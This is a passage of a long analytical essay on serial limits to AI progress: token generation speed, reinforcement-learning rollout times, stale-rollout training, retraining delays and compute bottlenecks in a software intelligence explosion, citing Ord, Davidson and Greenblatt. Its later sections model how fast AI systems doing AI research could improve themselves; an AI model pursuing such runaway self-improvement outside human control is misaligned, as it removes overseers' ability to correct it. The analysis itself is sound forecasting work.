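A model can process all the tokens of a training document or a user's prompt at once, because the whole text is known in advance. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, contrast this with generating text, where each forward pass produces one token and the next pass needs that token as input. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes, one after another.

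In every pass, the chips read all the active weights from main memory. They also read the stored context, or *key-value cache*, which holds the numbers that the model calculated for each earlier token and now compares with the newest one. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the cache of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of context to write one more. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which reduces the amount read to 6 gigabytes.

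### The speed limit

For a single text, the time per token is approximately

$$t_{\text{token}} = \frac{W + K}{B} + t_{\text{comm}}$$

where $W$ is the size of the active weights in bytes, $K$ the size of the stored context, $B$ the combined memory bandwidth of the chips and $t_{\text{comm}}$ the time they spend exchanging partial results. Arithmetic hardly matters, since the chips can do it while they read.

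A model with 100 billion active parameters at one byte each has 100 GB of weights, which the GPUs must read to generate each token. Eight GPUs with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, or 64 TB/s in total, can read them in 1.56 milliseconds, which would allow 640 tokens per second with a short context. But the GPUs also have to combine their results through operations called all-reduces. Erdil counts four per layer, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 per token. At 5 microseconds each, they add 2 milliseconds, and the speed falls to about 280 tokens per second.

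| Case | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.56 ms | 2.0 ms | 280 |
| Twice the memory bandwidth | 0.78 ms | 2.0 ms | 360 |
| Exchanges twice as fast | 1.56 ms | 1.0 ms | 390 |
| Exchanges of 1 microsecond | 1.56 ms | 0.4 ms | 510 |
| One million tokens of context, at 60 kilobytes each | 2.5 ms | 2.0 ms | 220 |

Adding GPUs shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges. In Erdil's simplest model, the time for an all-reduce grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, and the fastest group has

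$$n_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{t_{\text{read}}}{4L \, t_{\text{hop}}}\right)^{2/3}$$

members. Here $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time that one GPU would need to read all the weights, $L$ is the number of layers and $t_{\text{hop}}$ is the delay of one message. For the example, with messages of 1 microsecond, the best group has about 10 GPUs and produces about 340 tokens per second. A larger group would be slower, however much the developer was willing to pay.

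At the best group size, doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20%, while halving the message delay cuts it by more than a third. This helps explain why new GPUs have raised text generation speed so slowly. Erdil calculates that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per GPU generation from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by NVIDIA's research group, is more optimistic because it assumes much faster exchanges, taking 1.5 microseconds even among 128 chips. It finds that future hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new ways to generate several tokens at once. Extra memory bandwidth is largely wasted if exchanges take much longer than a microsecond. Shen and colleagues'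 fast all-reduce among four GPUs is close to that speed.

### One fast copy or many slow ones

A chip that generates one text at a time leaves almost all its arithmetic capacity unused. A Rubin GPU could use each weight for 456 tokens in the time it takes to fetch that weight, according to the balance point derived earlier. Companies generate many texts together so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Each text still needs its own stored context, so adding more texts eventually stops helping.

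Davies and colleagues calculated both extremes for Llama 3.1 405B, with about 4,000 tokens of context per text, on hypothetical chips based on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation:

| Chips | Tokens per second, one text | Total tokens per second, as many texts as fit in memory | Speed of each of those texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 17,000 | 43 |
| 32 | 290 | 84,000 | 31 |
| 128 | 776 | 337,000 | 28 |

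A model running on 128 chips can write a single text 28 times as fast as it writes each text in a full batch, but its total output then falls by a factor of more than 400. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between a few fast AI workers and many slower ones.

Sharing each read of the model's weights among many texts is less effective in mixture-of-experts models, because different texts use different experts. If DeepSeek-V3 selected its experts at random, 100 texts generated together would use about 96% of the experts in each layer, so the chips would have to read nearly the whole model at every step.

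Less extreme choices would be much cheaper if bandwidth were the only obstacle. By the earlier calculation, eight times as many chips at half the utilization work four times as fast. Erdil cites Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 argument that developers could in principle repeat this trade indefinitely to generate text faster. Communication delays prevent this because they don't shrink when the work is split into smaller pieces.

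Prices give some idea of the trade-off. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reported in February 2026 that the fast mode of Anthropic's best model at the time would cost $225 per million output tokens for long inputs, six times the standard $37.50.

### Speculative decoding and specialized chips

*Speculative decoding* gets around the one-token rule by letting a small, fast model guess ahead:

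1. The small model writes several tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five in one forward pass, as it would read a prompt.
3. The system accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely the two models considered it, and stops at the first rejection.
4. It replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution, and the small model continues from there.

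The acceptance rule ensures that the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone. If each guess has a probability $\alpha$ of being accepted and the small model makes $\gamma$ guesses, a round produces on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$, in the middle of the range that Erdil measured, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens. If the small model needs 0.5 milliseconds per guess, a round in the example takes about 6.1 milliseconds, and the speed rises from 280 to about 550 tokens per second. Erdil's full model likewise gives a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B at nearly the same cost per token.

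Specialized chips reduce the reading time instead. Cerebras makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that the weights stay on the wafers while tokens pass through the layers from one wafer to the next. But a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 23 wafers, whereas it would fit in the main memory of four Rubin GPUs. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, think on-chip memory alone is not enough, and note that both Cerebras and its competitor Groq later had to add external memory. They favour stacking memory directly on processors and redesigning networks to shorten delays, even if that reduces bandwidth.

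OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. The next table compares this with speeds measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and published in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*.

| Model (2026) | Tokens per second |
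|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54, implied by OpenAI's figures |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 |
| HyperNova 60B | 436 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 |

Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and then refines them over several passes. It is much less capable than the leading models, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast they could run.

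Faster text generation speeds up only part of what an AI agent does. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If generation was 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to something else, such as running programs. These are the vendor's own tests, but one would expect the overall speedup to be smaller than the speedup in generation.

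### A serial chain with little traffic

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating rollouts and updating the weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The *advantage* of an attempt compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

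If two of eight attempts succeed, each successful one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

Rollouts are independent, so distant sites can generate them without exchanging data with each other. Each site needs only the latest weights and sends back finished text. A million tokens, with the probability the model gave each one, take up about 8 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link delivers in 80 seconds. The chips that calculate the updates still need a fast network, but those that generate rollouts could be almost anywhere.

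Long rollouts can make reinforcement learning slow. A rollout of a million tokens takes 83 minutes at 200 tokens per second, which is about twice the measured speed of Claude Fable 5.2. If each round of rollouts needs the weights from the previous round, 1,000 rounds take 58 days, even if the weight updates take no time. More chips can generate more rollouts per round but can't shorten the round.

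| Tokens per rollout | One rollout at 200 tokens/s | 1,000 rounds at 200 tokens/s | 1,000 rounds at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 minutes | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 million | 83 minutes | 58 days | 15 days |
| 10 million | 14 hours | 19 months | 5 months |

With rollouts of 10 million tokens, the run would exceed Epoch AI's nine-month limit on worthwhile training runs if the model generated 200 tokens per second, but not if it generated 750. The number of rounds matters just as much, and it depends on how much a model can learn from one very large round, which is a question of critical batch size. The laws measured for ordinary training don't directly apply to reinforcement learning.

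### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

Rollouts differ greatly in length, so a developer who waits for the slowest one in each round leaves many chips idle. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the now common alternative. Some chips generate rollouts continuously, while others update the weights whenever enough rollouts have arrived and send out the new version without stopping generation. The drawback is *staleness*, which means that the model changes between the start of a rollout and its use in training.

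Asynchronous training can also shorten the serial chain. If a model can learn from rollouts that are up to 16 updates old, the developer can make 16 updates during each 83-minute rollout, and 1,000 updates take 3.6 days instead of 58. The speedup depends on how old rollouts can be and still be useful for training.

Without any correction, it tolerates rather little. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and refreshed the weights used for rollouts only once every $S$ updates. Beyond a certain *learning rate* (the size of each weight update), the model's scores suddenly collapsed. The highest stable learning rate $\eta$ fell roughly in inverse proportion to the interval:

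$$S \times \eta_{\max} \approx \text{constant}$$

This relationship could eliminate the saving in the example. If 16 times as many updates must each be one-sixteenth the size, the model changes about as much during each rollout as it would with one full-sized update. Developers can still tolerate some delay without lowering the learning rate, because they may not want to use the highest stable rate anyway. Song and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it, so a long period of rising scores doesn't prove that a run is stable.

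Training does much better with methods that correct for stale rollouts. Asynchronous systems from 2025 often limited how old a rollout could be, while newer methods change the update itself. *GAC* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with its method, Gradient Alignment Control, at a staleness of 16 averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for training without delay. Competing corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected training collapsed completely, while GAC remained stable. If this carries over to much larger models and longer tasks, most of the 16-fold saving is achievable.

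Long tasks are the hardest case, because a rollout grows staler while the model is still writing it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this from the staleness that builds up while finished rollouts wait to be used. Discarding the oldest rollouts could remove a disproportionate share of the harder problems, which tend to need longer answers. The paper instead proposes PACE, a method that fully counts staleness from waiting but gives less weight to staleness from generation when the model has changed little with respect to the text already written. Training with PACE reached its best result sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training did.

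### Should longer tasks slow progress?

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why some people had expected progress to slow. As tasks get longer, a model may have to work for days before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each unit of computation yields less feedback. Developers had also just increased the computation spent on reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude, and couldn't soon do so again. Yet progress appears to have continued at the same pace or faster, and in 2026 Patel offered a prize for the best explanation.

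The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives several possible answers in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* Developers may be getting far more out of their chips, mainly by fixing mistakes. He repeats a story that GPT-4's training initially added up many small numbers in a 16-bit format, which gives badly wrong totals when the sum is large. Fixing a few such errors could outweigh the slowdown from longer tasks. He also doubts that people can judge the rate of progress once models are about as capable as they are. Models may also have become better at long tasks through traits other than intelligence, such as a larger working memory or more persistence.

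Goedecke's doubt about human judgment is the weakest of these points, because the length of tasks AI systems complete can be measured, and he notes that it has grown at an accelerating rate. His explanation based on persistence is more promising. He suspects that training on longer transcripts taught models to keep going instead of giving up or taking shortcuts. That habit could carry over to tasks far longer than those in training, so developers wouldn't need to train on every length of task. But he offers no measurements for any of his explanations, and says even people inside AI companies probably don't know how much useful computation goes into a run.

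The computation required also looks like less of a problem when worked out. With 100 billion active parameters, applying the weights takes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP for a million-token rollout. The argument is right that this is a hundred times as much computation as a 10,000-token rollout needs, for the same single score. But 1,000 rounds of 10,000 million-token rollouts would total $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the likely size of the largest runs of late 2026. Even if generation were ten times less efficient than ordinary training, developers would have enough chips. For rollouts of this length, the 58 days are a more serious obstacle than the computation.

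A task that takes a person days may take a model much less time. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person over 300 hours to type at 40 words a minute. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 needed an average of 44 minutes for each task in its main set of tests. That is slow by current standards, but short enough for thousands of rounds of training in a few months.

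The argument is strongest for tasks where the model must wait for something other than its own text generation. If every rollout included a three-day experiment, 1,000 strictly sequential rounds would take more than eight years. Even with a tolerance of 16 updates, they would take about six months. Faster text generation would hardly change either figure.

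## Retraining time and the pace of self-improvement

A frontier model takes months to train. If AI researchers have to train each successor from scratch, they can pass on their improvements only once per training run, however fast they think. Three-month runs would allow at most four generations a year.

A limit on the number of generations is not a limit on how much each one gains. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates the two by modeling self-improvement as a series of cycles:

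$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n), \qquad t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

Here $A_n$ is AI capability after $n$ cycles, $f(A_n)$ is the next improvement, and $t_n$ is the time at which cycle $n$ ends. The *generation time* $T_n$ is how long cycle $n$ takes.

Suppose every cycle takes three months and $f(A) = A^2$. Once $A$ is large, its number of digits roughly doubles every three months, which is far faster than exponential growth. But $A$ is still finite on any given date, because only finitely many cycles fit before it. Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, and in those the same $f(A)$ produces a *singularity*, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord proves that with separate cycles, a singularity requires gains that add up without limit and cycle lengths that add up to a finite total. If the first cycle takes six months and each later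 one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into a year. If the $n$th cycle's length is instead proportional to $1/n$, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity.

A prediction of infinite capability is a sign that a model has stopped matching reality, so in practice something would end the acceleration. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a likely candidate. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, progress speeds up while the cycles get shorter, then becomes a fast but steady exponential once they reach their minimum length. Retraining time would then limit the speed of an explosion without preventing one. That speed could still be dangerous, since even a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

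### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organization Forethought, estimated the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He starts from a standard growth model, in which the efficiency of AI software, $A$, improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Better software gives a developer more AI labour from the same chips, which raises $r$. Duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lower it. The growth rate is $kA^{r-1}$, so if $r$ is above 1, the growth rate doubles each time software doubles $1/(r-1)$ times. Davidson's median estimate is about five doublings, which means $r = 1.2$, but he thinks it could take as few as two doublings or more than ten.

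This model assumes that developers can use each software improvement immediately. If they first have to train a new model, doubling the pace of progress means halving the training time as well as the research time. Davidson's solution is to use one software doubling to halve the training time, since a developer who needs half the computation to reach the same capability can train in half the time on the same chips. The pace then doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

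The growth model also gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite:

$$t^* = \frac{n \, d}{\ln 2}$$

Here $d$ is the initial doubling time and $n$ is the number of software doublings it takes to double the pace. If software initially doubles every month, raising $n$ from 5 to 6 lengthens the explosion from 7.2 to 8.7 months, or by 20%. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay in scenarios that would otherwise be faster. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling would be enough, retraining raises $n$ from 1 to 2 and doubles the length of the explosion.

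The calculation assumes that research and training happen one after the other, which is pessimistic because developers can keep improving their software while a model trains. It also makes the optimistic assumption that developers can divide training finely enough to run it in parallel. Davidson acknowledges that if they can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

### Why the delay depends on a sudden or gradual start

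Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which gives much longer delays. It begins just after a developer has trained an AI that can do all AI research, using $10^{29}$ FLOP over 100 days. The developer then uses half of its training chips to search for better algorithms and half to continue training the AI. As algorithms improve, each new operation adds more to the AI's capability, but the first 100 days of training account for most of the total at first. The total, measured by how much computation the original algorithms would have needed, is only 2.5 times as large after another 100 days and 13 times as large after 200.

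The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite. In the version without retraining, all the chips search for algorithms and every improvement takes effect immediately.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
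| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the initial training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than 10 months unless the parameters are extreme. If the initial run takes 30 days, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long, and Davidson expects it to last more than seven months in all but extreme cases.

The theoretical version gives a smaller delay because it assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as software progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast as in 2025, training is already much quicker. The spreadsheet starts with software progress at about that speed but runs still taking three months. It therefore represents a case where AI systems take over AI research suddenly, before anyone has had a reason to shorten training.

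Only part of the spreadsheet's delay comes from waiting for models to train. Using half the chips for training also halves the speed of the search for algorithms, which by itself would double the length of the explosion. Training time accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5 to 1.75 in the 100-day case, and at most 1.25 in the 30-day case. However, the spreadsheet assumes developers can keep adding to an existing model's training, so it understates the delay if they have to start from scratch.

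### How short a run can get

When a developer halves both the computation and the training time, the number of chips stays the same, but each weight update has to finish faster. Under the Chinchilla rule, half the computation means about 29% fewer parameters and 29% fewer tokens. With the same batch size, the run then needs 29% fewer updates but has half the time, so each update has to take about 29% less time. Repeated halvings eventually leave too little time per update to keep the chips busy.

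Both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's ceilings scale with the square of the training time, so they are 100 times lower for a nine-day run than for a 90-day one. The cliff drops to about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

The next table compares the ceilings with what a fixed cluster could do. The cluster is large enough to complete a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, which is the run size the trend predicts for late 2026. As training time shortens, the cliff based on Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes falls faster than the other ceilings, roughly as training time to the power 2.5, because smaller runs also have smaller critical batches.

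| Length of run | Run on the same chips (FLOP) | Original cliff | Cliff with Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes | Original latency wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $5 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 30 days | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 9 days | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $1 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{29}$ |
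| 1 day | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ |

With the original batch of 4 million tokens, the cluster reaches the cliff when runs last about 22 days. Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes can shorten runs to about 30 hours before the cluster reaches it. Runs could be even shorter, but utilization would keep falling.

Davidson's scenario leaves less room to shorten training because its first run is 20 times larger. A run of $10^{29}$ FLOP in 100 days would already be past the original cliff. With Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes, the developer could shorten runs to about nine days. If only one software doubling in six goes toward shorter training, runs reach that length after about 21 doublings, a two-million-fold improvement. If software can't improve that much, the explosion ends before limits on parallelism stop training from getting faster.

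Larger batches are the most direct way to keep short runs efficient. Making the batch ten times larger offsets making the run ten times shorter, so a batch of 40 million tokens would bring the nine-day cliff back to $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. DeepSeek has already trained with batches larger than that.

However, developers may not want to use a batch as large as the critical size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' formula, subtracted 20% for safety and rounded down to a power of two. This can make the batch as small as 40% of the critical size, which would cut the ceilings to 16% of what they would be at the critical size. The gradual batch increase that Merrill and colleagues tested could instead raise the ceilings. If a large run also needed 43% fewer updates, its ceilings would be about three times higher.

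More efficient software reduces serial training time more when it saves data than when it saves parameters. According to Schaipp's fitted law, the number of updates needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size. A method that halves the tokens a model needs would therefore halve its updates at a given batch size. A method that halves the parameters would leave the updates almost unchanged and would save serial time mainly by removing layers, about 17% of them under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's depth rule.

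These floors matter for the fastest published scenarios. In the AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the speedup in AI progress rises from 2-fold to 100-fold within a few years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which is skeptical of an explosion, points out that these speedups include the time needed to train the AIs. Making a 90-day run 100 times shorter would leave less than 22 hours, slightly below the 30-hour floor. Progress could still be 100 times as fast with longer runs if each generation brought a larger improvement.

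### How long frontier runs last

So far, training runs have been getting longer. The 1.4-fold annual growth mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's data on 38 leading language models and has a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the compute used in frontier runs would have grown 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold if run length had stayed fixed.

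Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run can get before a later start with newer hardware and methods would be better. If the run must finish by time $T$, and the value of each day of training grows at a continuous rate $g$ as the start date $S$ moves later, the total value of the run is proportional to

$$e^{gS}(T - S)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives

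$$T - S = \frac{1}{g}$$

Sevilla and colleagues found that the best length for a training run is 3.6 years if only hardware improves, but software progress shortens it. Epoch AI now assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. The formula then gives $1/(\ln 3 + \ln 1.35) = 0.71$ years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is a full year, Epoch AI's central estimate is 2029.

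The same formula suggests that training runs would get shorter during a software intelligence explosion even if nobody tried to shorten them. If algorithms became twice as efficient every month, as Davidson assumes, the best length for a run would be about 42 days. A developer who trained for longer would be using outdated methods for too much of the run. This supports the gradual version of Davidson's argument, in which training gets shorter as research speeds up.

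On the current trend, however, the largest training runs may last eight or nine months in 2027. If AI systems suddenly took over AI research then, the first retraining would take much longer than the 100 days in Davidson's spreadsheet. Developers could train a smaller model first, which would be less capable at the outset but would let them benefit from new algorithms sooner.

### Improvement without full retraining

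Developers can also improve an AI without training a new base model. They can train an existing one further, give it better tools and instructions, or make it cheaper to run. Davidson leaves most of these improvements out of his retraining estimates and thinks that large enough ones could allow a very fast takeoff.

OpenAI's recent releases show how much a developer can do this way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in less than a year. Only GPT-5.5 was a fully retrained base model, and it came out in April 2026, 14 months after the previous one, GPT-4.5. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reports did better than GPT-5.5 on a set of biology analyses while using fewer tokens.

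The time between releases is a poor measure of generation time, though. GPT-5.5 came out about six weeks after GPT-5.4, according to the newsletter Natural 20 (2026). But a developer can train one model while finishing another, so a full retraining can take far longer than that. Some releases also bring only small improvements. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded at the launch that it is probably hard to tell the models apart now that there are so many.

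Further training with reinforcement learning has its own serial limit. In the earlier example with million-token rollouts, the training took between about four and 58 days, depending on how outdated the rollouts were allowed to be. That could be much faster than a full retraining, but training on longer tasks would take more time.

Changes to an AI's tools and instructions can take effect within seconds. Ord expects the gains from these changes to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same, because they improve only a small part of the system. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a related reason to doubt that cheaper AI labour is enough to keep research accelerating. Standard growth models treat many copies of a weaker AI as equivalent to one stronger AI. If the weaker AI can't do some research tasks, more copies speed up only the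 other tasks, and the tasks it can't do increasingly limit overall progress. The developer would then need a more capable model.

Further training can also produce a more capable model, so this argument doesn't prove that developers need to start from scratch. How often they need to is an empirical question, and the answer could change as models improve. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their current generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning. If initial training still took several months while progress accelerated, most of that progress would have to come from improving existing models.

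## Experiments and parallel AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

AI systems that took over AI research would still need chips to test their ideas. During a software intelligence explosion, their number could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, so they might run short of chips for experiments. They might also duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Even unlimited chips wouldn't prevent this, because they wouldn't make research easier to divide.

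### Small experiments and tests near frontier scale

Experiments on small models can run at the same time without exchanging data, so they can be on different racks or at different sites. An experiment near frontier scale is a large training run, with the same limits on memory, network traffic and latency as any other.

The next table shows how many experiments could run at once at a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the current record, if each had to finish in a day. The assumptions are 40% utilization and a frontier run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

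| Size compared with the frontier run | FLOP | H100-equivalents per experiment | Experiments at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-millionth | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 145 | 10,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 14,500 | 100 |
| One-hundredth | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.4 million | 1 |

Each of the smallest experiments would fit in a single rack of Rubin GPUs, so the links between racks wouldn't matter. The largest experiment would need almost the whole site and would be slightly above the utilization cliff for a one-day run, which is about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP even with Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes.

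The developer could avoid the cliff by running nine of the largest tests at once, each on a ninth of the chips, and waiting nine days for the results. This produces just as many tests in total, so for large experiments the interconnect limits how soon results arrive more than how many a developer can get. The wait matters most when each test depends on the one before, because ten nine-day tests in a row take three months regardless of how many researchers there are.

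### A formula for combining researchers and chips

Economists often describe how two inputs work together with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ the computing power for experiments and $L$ the amount of research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of $K$ and $L$, and the exponent $\rho$ sets how easily one can replace the other. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, and more labor always helps. If $\rho$ is negative, progress has a maximum speed, however much labor is added.

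With equal weights, an exponent of −0.5 and a fixed stock of chips, the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{4}{\left(1 + 1/\sqrt{L}\right)^2}$$

A hundred times more labor makes progress $4/1.1^2 = 3.3$ times as fast. As labor grows without limit, $1/\sqrt{L}$ vanishes and the speedup approaches 4. The table compares this case with two milder ones:

| Research labor | $\rho = -0.5$ | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = 0$ |
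|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.3× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 3.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 4.0× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 4× | 32× | no limit |

The values in the three columns are close together at 10 times today's labor and far apart at 100,000 times, so we can learn little about where the ceiling is from a modest increase in research labor.

### The case that chips would hold research back

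Machine learning researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it. Better planning can make some experiments unnecessary, but skeptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that these savings eventually run out. New ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, the rate of progress would peak and then fall.

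Epoch AI quantified this argument with an estimate from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval found in 2014 that labor and capital are hard to substitute for each other. Their result corresponds to an exponent of about −0.4. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson calculates that this would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace. Estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put that limit between roughly 2 and 100 times the current pace.

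Skeptics can also point to the history of AI, in which software improved while computing power was growing very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that some of the software gains may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large benefits at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Researchers limited to small experiments could overlook the next such idea.

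### Davidson's replies

Davidson considers the economic estimates a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. The median answer was sixfold.

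Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or improve the tools and instructions around an existing model. Chips would be a hard limit only if all such changes required more of them.

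Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers.

Skeptics can answer that the tests that count are those near frontier scale. Better algorithms don't make those more plentiful, because developers use the savings to train a more capable frontier model, and a test at 1% of its size still takes 1% of the computation. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such tests has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. The number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have made up for the loss,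 but that would be evidence that labor can partly replace large experiments.

Davidson concludes that the exponent is probably between −0.2 and 0, so chips would limit progress only in the later stages of an explosion. This conclusion relies heavily on his judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speedup below 10 is implausible. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could raise *effective* training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. This measure counts algorithmic gains as if they were extra computation.

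### Greenblatt's objection to the formula

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to extrapolating the formula at all. The formula is symmetric in labor and chips, so an exponent of −0.5 also implies that unlimited chips could speed up today's researchers at most fourfold. By his estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years to 2025, while research labor grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. When two inputs grow this unequally, the formula implies that output soon depends almost entirely on the scarcer one.

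Suppose chips and labor were in balance as research inputs in 2012, and labor has since grown 1,000-fold. With an exponent of −0.5, unlimited extra chips would now speed up research by less than 1%, which would make it hard to explain why developers spend so much on them. If the inputs are instead in balance today, unlimited extra researchers would have sped up research in 2012 by less than 1%, which is also hard to believe.

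Davidson accepts this objection to the simple formula but thinks it is weaker if $K$ stands for the number of experiments near frontier scale. That number has changed far less than raw computing power, so the past decade tests the formula less severely. Whether chips would be a bottleneck therefore depends largely on how well researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

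### An estimate from company spending

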